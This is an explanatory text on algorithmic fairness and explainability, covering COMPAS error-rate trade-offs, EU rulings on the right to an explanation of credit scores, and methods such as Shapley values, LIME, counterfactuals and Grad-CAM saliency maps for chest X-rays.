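Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with 0.3.

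| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags (previous row ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group. That group has more reoffenders to flag, so at a fixed PPV the tool also flags more people by mistake. The group also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

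In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova concludes that when reoffending rates differ like this, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal false-positive rates, unequal false-negative rates, or both, unless it never flags anyone by mistake. Changing the cutoff doesn't help. The gap in error rates was still large when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, which is the cutoff some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

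Equivant could have aimed for equal false-positive rates instead. But according to the formula, if COMPAS had lowered the rate for black defendants to 23%, and 63% of those it flagged had still gone on to reoffend, it would have missed 62% of black reoffenders, compared with 48% of white ones.

The two sides measured different things. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely such a person is to reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false-positive rate. Publishing the weights would show how COMPAS calculates a score, but not which kind of equality a court should prefer.

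The choice also depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a high score added 24 months to a sentence, then going by ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than white defendants who would not. If a high score led to drug treatment or help finding work, as the developers of COMPAS partly intended, a false positive would do much less harm.

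The base rates may be misleading, because the data record arrests, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the 12-point difference comes from policing. Chouldechova's formula holds for any definition of reoffending, so it cannot show whether this one is fair.

### Splitting a gap into statistical bias, variance and noise

Factors other than base rates can also cause a model to make more errors for one group. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag split each group's error into statistical bias, variance and noise, which soundly connects the bias-variance decomposition to fairness.

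For yes-or-no predictions, a majority vote among the retrained models takes the place of their average. Statistical bias is how often the vote differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is how often a single model departs from the vote, and it counts as negative where the vote is wrong, since departing from a wrong vote gives the right answer. Noise is still the error that no model could avoid, with an adjustment for cases where the model departs from the best possible prediction. Writing N, B and V for the average noise, bias and variance in groups 0 and 1, the gap in error is:

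gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Source of error | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias | 3% | 4% | 1 point | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 5% | 12% | 7 points | More training data, especially from group 1 |
| Noise | 12% | 14% | 2 points | New information about each person |
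| Total | 20% | 30% | 10 points | |

Collecting more data would do the most good here. If noise caused most of the gap, more data of the same kind would not close it. A developer could still equalize the error rates by worsening predictions for the better-served group, but Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify in medicine or criminal justice, where each additional error can do serious harm.

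Chen and colleagues tested the approach on census records of 32,561 people, using a random forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year without gender as an input. The model wrongly put 44.8% of high-earning women below the threshold, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men. In a separate test, increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut this gap in false negatives by 40%, so variance had caused a good part of it. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and Chen and colleagues estimated that this gap would still be about 8 points with unlimited data.

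They then looked for groups of people in which the gap was unusually wide. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the census questions explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories. They did not test whether this would work.

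In another experiment, they predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic and black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, so unequal base rates can't explain why the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups.

The method has practical limits. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data, but *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* notes that they often can't measure noise or statistical bias directly, because they don't have the best possible predictor to compare with. Outsiders can't retrain COMPAS without the company's data and procedure. Chen and colleagues also set aside the problem of prejudiced records, so their method would not detect a gap that comes from unequal policing.

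Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness measures for small groups often raise false alarms. ProPublica's analysis of who received medium or high scores, which adjusted for age, criminal record and other factors, contains a likely example. The estimated effect of being Native American was about three times that of being black, but its standard error was eleven times as large. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and leave the question open when there is too little data.

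### Lay people and simpler models

The case for using a secret formula would be stronger if it predicted much better than the alternatives. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked 400 people recruited online to predict which Broward County defendants would reoffend, based on short descriptions that gave only each defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

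Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. Their logistic regression, which used the same few facts as the participants, reached 68%. An earlier study that Justice Abrahamson cites in Loomis found that a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted as well as COMPAS.

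Lin and colleagues also show that the original experiment was unusually favourable to people. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, and about half of the defendants had reoffended. When the task was to predict violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people with feedback and 60% for people without it. Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time.

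A fairer test is whether a method ranks offenders correctly by risk. In a data set with ten additional facts about each offender, the half that people considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than picking at random. The figure was 74% for a different commercial tool and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression. These results support using a statistical model over unaided judgement, but not keeping it secret, since a simple model that anyone could publish did at least as well as the commercial tools in these comparisons.

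### Attempts to reconstruct the score

Several groups have tried to explain COMPAS's secret formula post hoc by fitting models to its scores. Rudin and colleagues object that the public data omit many of the answers COMPAS uses. For example, if younger defendants more often report having no job, a model that includes age but not employment will attribute the effect of unemployment to age.

They try to avoid this with their own method. At each age, they looked for people with no criminal history before their current arrest. Under the documented formula, such a person should have the lowest possible score for that age if their other answers also indicate low risk. If COMPAS subtracts a fixed amount for each year of age, as its documentation indicates, the lowest scores plotted against age should fall along a straight line.

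Rudin and colleagues estimate that the raw violence score falls with age along a curve. An extra year lowers it by 0.205 below age 22, by 0.070 between 22 and 34, and by 0.025 after 48. The company's description of its model therefore appears to be wrong or misleading, and nobody outside the company had noticed. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a conjecture. They fitted the curve to about 100 people and had no answers to the 12 questions on education and work.

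The age curve matters for another of ProPublica's findings, that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score even after adjusting for age, criminal record and later offending. Rudin and colleagues write that this analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age, and that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race once the curve is taken out. ProPublica's published model actually sorted people into three age bands, which avoids assuming a straight line but treats an 18-year-old the same as a 24-year-old, so it could still miss a steep effect among the young. This dispute doesn't affect the false-positive and false-negative rates, which ProPublica calculated by counting. But Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, so unequal error rates alone do not show that a formula uses race or a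 proxy for it.

They also found people with low scores despite long criminal records. The formula might give criminal history little weight, or someone might have typed in the wrong data, and an outsider can't tell which. Defendants have received incorrect COMPAS scores because of errors in their records and had no way to correct the decision afterwards. If the weights were public, a defence lawyer could correct the error, recalculate the score and show the judge the difference.

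## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

Eric Loomis could not make the company behind COMPAS explain his risk score. In the European Union, people can demand an explanation of some automated decisions even if the company regards its method as a trade secret. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, but lawyers disputed for years whether the regulation contained it. The word "explanation" appears in the preamble, which is not binding. Article 15, which is binding, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on what that phrase means in a case about a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

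### What the customer found out

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, identified in court papers only as CK, because she had failed an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in such assessments, had carried it out. The dispute went through several Austrian authorities before the CJEU gave its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

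The data protection authority had ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment to CK. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how the firm had reached the score.

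The firm still disclosed nothing more, and the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court. The court noticed that the information the firm had given CK showed very good credit standing, while its actual profile of her apparently treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If so, the firm had explained a score that played no part in the refusal.

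The Vienna court appointed an expert to list what the firm would have to disclose. The list included CK's personal data, the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Some of this information could concern other people, and the firm considered some of it secret. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU how much the GDPR required the firm to disclose.

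### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU suspended CK's case until it had decided a German case about which decisions the law covers. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In those two cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision. The right to information about the logic covers at least the same kind of decision, so a company that had not made a "decision" might not have to explain anything.

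A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The CJEU (2023) rejected the argument after applying three conditions. There must be a decision, it must come solely from automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The third condition was met because the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score therefore counts as a decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

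The German court had warned that a different answer would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closes that gap, at least for lenders who nearly always follow the score. Their records can show how often they follow it, which makes this a better test than the Wisconsin judge's assurance that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The ruling's effect is less clear when a lender treats the score as one factor among several.

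### What an explanation must contain

In CK's case the CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the GDPR's official translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise that the information should be useful, the Spanish and Polish ones that it should be important, and the English and German ones can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court decided that these meanings complement each other. It also reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for them. It concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

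The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, adds that the person must also be able to understand how the company used the data. A complicated calculation does not excuse a company from this duty.

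A company cannot meet the requirement with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This rules out much of the Vienna expert's list as an explanation for CK, although the formula could still be useful to someone checking it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. The suggestion is not an order, because the CJEU interprets EU law and the Vienna court decides the case. The firm must also explain how it arrived at the profile it actually used, and why the result differed from the one it had sent to CK.

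Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. That may not include the formula. Austria had a law that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

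### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The person concerned can request an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants and evaluate students. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

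This right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whose application a clerk decided after looking at a score. It is a claim against the organisation that used the system, which in CK's case would be the phone operator. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it would probably add little for CK. The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a formula that gives a few facts equal weight might not count as an AI system.

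Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, amends Articles 77 and 95 but no article between them, so Article 86 is unchanged. Holistic AI, a company that sells help with compliance, gives the amended timetable on its page *Article 113*. The timetable keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies.

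Article 86 may not yet be much use in practice. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The Omnibus also largely exempts systems already in use when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender that kept its present model could avoid Article 86 for years. The delay does not affect the GDPR, which remains the stronger basis for a claim like CK's.

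### The American duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. A federal rule, Regulation B, still requires those reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, often from a standard numbered list, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits.

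The American duty is in some ways stronger than the European one, because it applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. "Equal weighting" would clearly fail as a reason, since it doesn't identify any fact that counted against CK. But a list of principal reasons doesn't show how the lender combined them, or how much lower the balances would have had to be for approval.

When a complex model has combined hundreds of inputs, both systems leave the technical problem of working out which were the principal reasons for the result, or what change would have altered it.

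### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. Shapley values are a popular way to calculate these scores. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of joint work. SHAP, a widely used method, applies them to a model's inputs.

Suppose CK's credit score is 20 and the average is 50. The model uses two facts about her, her payment arrears and her address. If we know only about the arrears, the expected score is 35. If we know only the address, it is 45. Together the two facts lower the score by 30 points, but how much of that drop we attribute to each depends on which one we learn first.

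| Order | Effect of arrears | Effect of address |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears first | 35 − 50 = −15 | 20 − 35 = −15 |
| Address first | 20 − 45 = −25 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −20 | −10 |

Arrears get −20 and address gets −10, which add up to the 30-point gap. For n inputs, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include input i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the expected score when we know only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the expected score from learning input i. Ten inputs can come in 3,628,800 orders, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use a shortcut that suits the type of model.

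The values are easy to misread as advice. The four scores below produce exactly the averages used above if one applicant in six has arrears, half live in CK's district, and arrears are unrelated to district.

| | CK's district | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 20 | 50 |
| No arrears | 50 | 56 |

If CK paid off her arrears, her score would rise by 30 points, not 20. Moving to another district would also raise it by 30, even though her address has a Shapley value of only −10. The model penalises the combination of arrears and her district much more than either fact alone. Shapley values divide that penalty between the two facts by comparing CK with the average applicant. They don't measure how her score would change if she changed only one of them.

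There is also more than one way to calculate the expected score when some facts are unknown. For example, a different model might ignore addresses and give a score of 40 to people with arrears and 60 to everyone else. Half of the applicants have arrears, and they all live in one district, where no other applicants live. One method draws the unknown facts from all applicants. Knowing the address then doesn't change the expected score, so for an applicant with arrears, the arrears get −10 and the address gets 0. The other method draws the unknown facts only from applicants who share the known facts. The address then reveals that the person has arrears, so each fact gets −5, even though the model doesn't use the address.

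This could matter legally because German law, quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, forbids credit scores calculated only from address data and requires companies to notify people before using their address in a score. Someone who received the second version might complain about a use of their address that never happened.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the case, rather than dividing up the score. For CK, the copies might have a different income or address, and those most similar to her would count the most in the fit. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and its weights are the explanation.

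Someone has to decide how similar a copy must be to count, and the choice trades statistical bias against variance. If the neighbourhood is too wide, the formula averages over behaviour irrelevant to the applicant, and if it is too narrow, there are too few useful copies and the result changes from one run to the next.

Suppose a score is 20 for monthly incomes up to €1,500, rises by 5 points per €100 to reach 30 at €1,700, and then stays there. An applicant earns €1,600. The model's scores also scatter by about 2 points around this pattern, as can happen when a model is made of many decision trees. LIME makes 1,000 copies of the applicant with incomes spread evenly from €1,200 to €2,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, copies inside the neighbourhood count fully and the others are ignored. The typical error of the fitted slope is roughly the scatter divided by (spread of incomes × √number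 of copies counted).

| Neighbourhood | Copies that count | Average answer per €100 | Typical error between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within €400 | 1,000 | 1.8 points | under 0.1 |
| Within €100 | 250 | 5 points | 0.2 |
| Within €10 | 25 | 5 points | 7 |

The widest neighbourhood gives a stable but wrong answer. The narrowest is right on average, but a single run could easily suggest that earning more lowers the score. The middle one works well only because it matches the steep part of the curve, and a user who knew the curve well enough to choose it would not need LIME. Repeated runs on breast cancer data in *S-LIME* showed that instability also occurs in practice.

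### Different methods, different reasons

Different methods could also give CK different explanations of the same score. The Shapley values for her four-score table were −20 for arrears and −10 for the address. A LIME-style formula that gave all four combinations equal weight would assign 18 points to each fact. One that used only CK's case and the two cases that differ from hers in a single fact would assign 30 to each. A lender that had to give one principal reason would name the arrears under the first method, but would have a tie under the other two. None of these calculations is mistaken, because they measure different things about the same model.

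*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter most, and sometimes about whether an input raises or lowers the output. The practitioners in the study generally had no principled way to choose between methods. This gives a company some freedom to pick the explanation that suits it. Researchers have also shown that a developer can build a model to mislead such methods.

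An explanation can also be less faithful for some groups of people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four methods that imitate a black box with a simpler model. Some were local, like LIME, and others global. The data came from four settings:

| Prediction | People | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex |
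| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Race |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Race |

They measured how closely the simple model's outputs matched those of the black box, which is the easiest part of faithfulness to test. The average difference between groups reached 7%. For a disadvantaged group, the match was up to 21% worse than the average for everyone. A company that reports only the overall figure could therefore overstate how reliable its explanations are for the people who most need to challenge a decision. Retraining the simple models to give more weight to poorly served groups reduced the gaps in some cases but did not remove them.

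Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that an explanation can misrepresent fairness when its errors differ between groups. Suppose a black box approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the simple model that explains it approves 55% of men and 45% of women. The simple model's approval rate is 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women, so it shows a gap of 10 points when the real one is 20. The amount by which it misstates the gap always equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups. A regulator who checked only the explanation could therefore miss half of the disparity, although comparing the black box's own approval rates would reveal all of it.

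In a simulation by Balagopalan and colleagues, larger gaps in faithfulness could make decisions less accurate for some groups. This is concerning, but it doesn't show how real people would respond to such explanations.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up responsibility for a score. A program usually looks for the smallest change that would have altered the result:

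find the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≥ t

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ the altered version, f the model and t the pass mark. If the pass mark in CK's example is 40, either having no arrears or having an address in another district would have got her the contract. If it is 52, she would have needed both changes.

Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement by running the altered data through it. A statement that passes this check is exactly true of the model, whereas a LIME formula is only approximately true. But it is true only of the model that made the decision, so if the firm retrains the model before CK applies again, she might pay off her arrears and still be refused.

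A decision often has many possible counterfactuals, and the definition of "closest" determines which one the program finds. That definition has to compare unlike changes, such as €100 more income and a move across town. The program may suggest an impossible change, such as becoming younger, unless the developer forbids it. The firm could also choose a counterfactual that hides something, as the bank did when it concealed the role of gender. With a pass mark of 40, the firm could tell CK about her arrears without revealing that her address had also been decisive.

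Most counterfactual methods give a single point, such as "if your income had been €1,950". An interval counterfactual gives a range for each input, such as an income between €1,900 and €2,300 and arrears below €50. The applicant learns more about where the decision boundary lies and doesn't have to hit an exact figure.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges help people more than points do. They cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods test them with users. In their online experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Each participant saw the model's predictions with either no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

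The first task was to estimate the true price of a house after seeing its details, the AI's prediction and any explanation. The coefficients below measure how much each explanation changed the error compared with no explanation, after adjusting for gender, education and age. A more negative number means a larger reduction in error.

| Explanation | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
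| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In a later task, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Again, only the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01). This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Participants in every group then chose the AI most of the time.

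Interval explanations beat no explanation, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, and the point counterfactuals came close to the usual threshold of 0.05. These results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior for both understanding and trust. The first task is also a doubtful measure of understanding, because participants could see the AI's prediction and improve their estimates just by moving closer to it. In a more direct test after this task, participants had to predict the AI's output for new houses, and none of the explanations significantly improved their performance.

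The trust result also concerns reliance rather than calibrated trust, because the comparison does not show whether intervals helped participants notice when the AI was wrong. Choosing the AI more often was probably sensible in this experiment, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. They were also estimating prices, not trying to understand or contest a decision about themselves.

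### Which explanations could satisfy the Court

A LIME formula seems the least likely to meet the CJEU's test. It describes a substitute model that the firm fitted afterwards, but the court asked for the procedure and principles actually applied. CK might also get two different explanations if she asked twice. A company could reduce this risk by repeating the calculation and checking the formula against the real model near her case, but it would then make more sense to report what the real model does.

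Shapley values could form part of an adequate explanation. CK would learn from them that both her arrears and her address counted against her, and roughly how much. The firm would have to calculate them in a way that doesn't attribute any of the result to data the model ignores. It would also need to explain that −20 is a comparison with the average applicant, not the number of points she could gain.

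A counterfactual is the strongest candidate, since the court suggested one. It is short, and CK could use it to decide whether to correct her data, pay a debt or contest the refusal. But a single counterfactual probably shouldn't be enough, because the court also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. If CK heard only about her arrears, she would have no reason to object to the use of her address. The company should therefore list all the data it used and give several counterfactuals, including any in which changing a single fact would have changed the result. The experiment with house prices gives a weak reason to prefer ranges to single values.

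An additive scorecard, like the pneumonia model, would make this much easier. The firm could send CK a short table with the points for each fact about her, the total and the pass mark. The table would show the actual calculation, and she could work out the counterfactuals herself. It would also disclose part of the formula, and if enough customers shared their tables, a competitor could reconstruct the rest. An authority or court would have to decide whether that risk justified showing her less.

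None of these methods would have prevented what apparently happened to CK, who was told about one score when a different one had led to the refusal. She could not have discovered this from the explanation alone, however clear it was. An authority with access to the model could check a counterfactual by running the model twice, first with her real data to confirm the refusal and then with the altered data to confirm that the result changes.

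## Heat maps over chest X-rays

A neural network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, often 256 by 256. A single pixel means nothing to a doctor or a patient, whereas an applicant can understand a credit model's named inputs, such as income and arrears. Researchers therefore usually explain an image classifier with a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it influenced one output and shows the scores as a heat map over the image.

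### From pixels to a diagnosis

Most networks that read X-rays are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Suppose every row of a 3×3 filter is −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch where every row of pixels is 2, 5, 8, each row gives 6 and the sum is 18. This filter responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the right, such as one side of the heart's outline. The sums, with negative ones replaced by zero, form a new grid called a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs.

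Later layers apply filters to these feature maps, so they can respond to combinations of edges and then to larger structures. The maps also get smaller in later layers, and in some well-known networks the last ones are only 14×14. The network's final layers combine these final maps into a score for each diagnosis. Training sets the weights in every filter, usually from labels such as "pneumonia" that don't include its location in the image.

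The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one diagnosis's score S with respect to the image x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient for each pixel is the rate at which the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel.

A pixel can strongly affect the score and still have a gradient of zero. Suppose a white letter on the X-ray adds to the score, and its contribution rises steadily from 0 to 3 as the letter's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 3. At a brightness of 0.9, a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is 0. But blacking out the letter would lower the score by 3. Integrated Gradients accounts for this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from a black image to the real one and multiplying by the change in brightness. The gradient is 6 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5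 and 0 from there to 0.9, so the letter gets 0.5 × 6 = 3.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients tend to look like scattered specks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a smoother map that uses the last feature maps instead of the pixels:

αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

The method multiplies each feature map Aₖ by its weight αₖ, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose a network has two feature maps, each 2×2.

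| Part of image | Map 1 | Its gradient | Map 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 4 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average gradient | | 0.5 | | −0.25 | | |

The sum for the top left is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2. A program then stretches the small grid over the X-ray, with the top left brightest.

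Averaging the gradients discards information about where in the image they were large. Using each position's own gradients would give 3.2 at the top left and 0.8 at the bottom right, a ratio of four to one instead of the heat map's two to one. The heat map also omits the −1 at the bottom left, where the network found evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because in photographs they probably belong to other objects, such as the dog when the question is about the cat. But a doctor reading an X-ray might want to see evidence against pneumonia.

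Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps could locate objects. They drew a box around the hottest area in each photograph and counted an error if the network named the wrong object or the box was in the wrong place. The error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for pixel gradients. The network named the wrong object in 30.4% of the photographs, so in another 26.1% it named the right object but the box was in the wrong place.

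A coarse map can show where the cat is but not why the network called it a "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM adds detail such as stripes by multiplying the map by the output of another method, Guided Backpropagation, which calculates pixel gradients but sets negative values to zero at each layer as it works backward through the network.

### Randomizing the network

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones. Neither network has what the original learned from the real labels, so a faithful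 map should change substantially.

They ran the tests on photographs and on small images of digits and clothing.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed |
| Gradient × pixel value | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map of a bird when every weight in the network was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The stripes that seemed to explain "tiger cat" may therefore have come mostly from the photograph.

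The results were mixed because both methods multiply the gradients by the pixel's value, so a black background stays black and a bright object stays visible whatever the gradients are. Randomizing the weights scrambled the positive and negative scores, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication, the Integrated Gradients maps did respond to randomized weights.

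*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the choice of task may have distorted the results. If an image contains only one object, maps from a trained network and a random one could both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed too, since it highlighted the object each network had learned to name. This weakens the case against that method, but the paper does not dispute that a map can't explain a network it doesn't depend on.

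Even a map that passes may not highlight the right pixels. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network in some way, and nobody has a list of the right pixels to compare it with.

### Comparing the maps with radiologists

A radiologist's outline of the disease can substitute for such a list. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the hot area overlapped with the outline and how often the hottest point fell inside it. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, the study covered seven saliency methods and ten common conditions, and every method did consistently worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM fell furthest below the human benchmark on conditions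 that were small or had complex shapes, and that it located disease better when the network was more confident.

Part of the gap comes from the coarse grid. If an X-ray covers 35 × 35 cm and the last feature map is 14×14, each cell covers 2.5 × 2.5 cm, or 6.25 cm². A round nodule 1 cm across has an area of about 0.8 cm². Even if the network relied only on the nodule and Grad-CAM highlighted only the cell containing it, the nodule would fill only about 13% of the highlighted area.

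A mismatch between a heat map and a radiologist's outline can also mean that the map is right and the network relied on something other than the disease. Overlap with the outline measures the map's agreement with the radiologist, not its faithfulness to the network.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tried to measure faithfulness more directly on chest X-rays. The test starts with only the pixels that a map ranks highest and records the network's score as more of the image is restored. With a good map, the score should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. The best method, a variant of Integrated Gradients, had an area of 0.735, compared with 0.683 for pixels chosen at random and only 0.594 for Grad-CAM.

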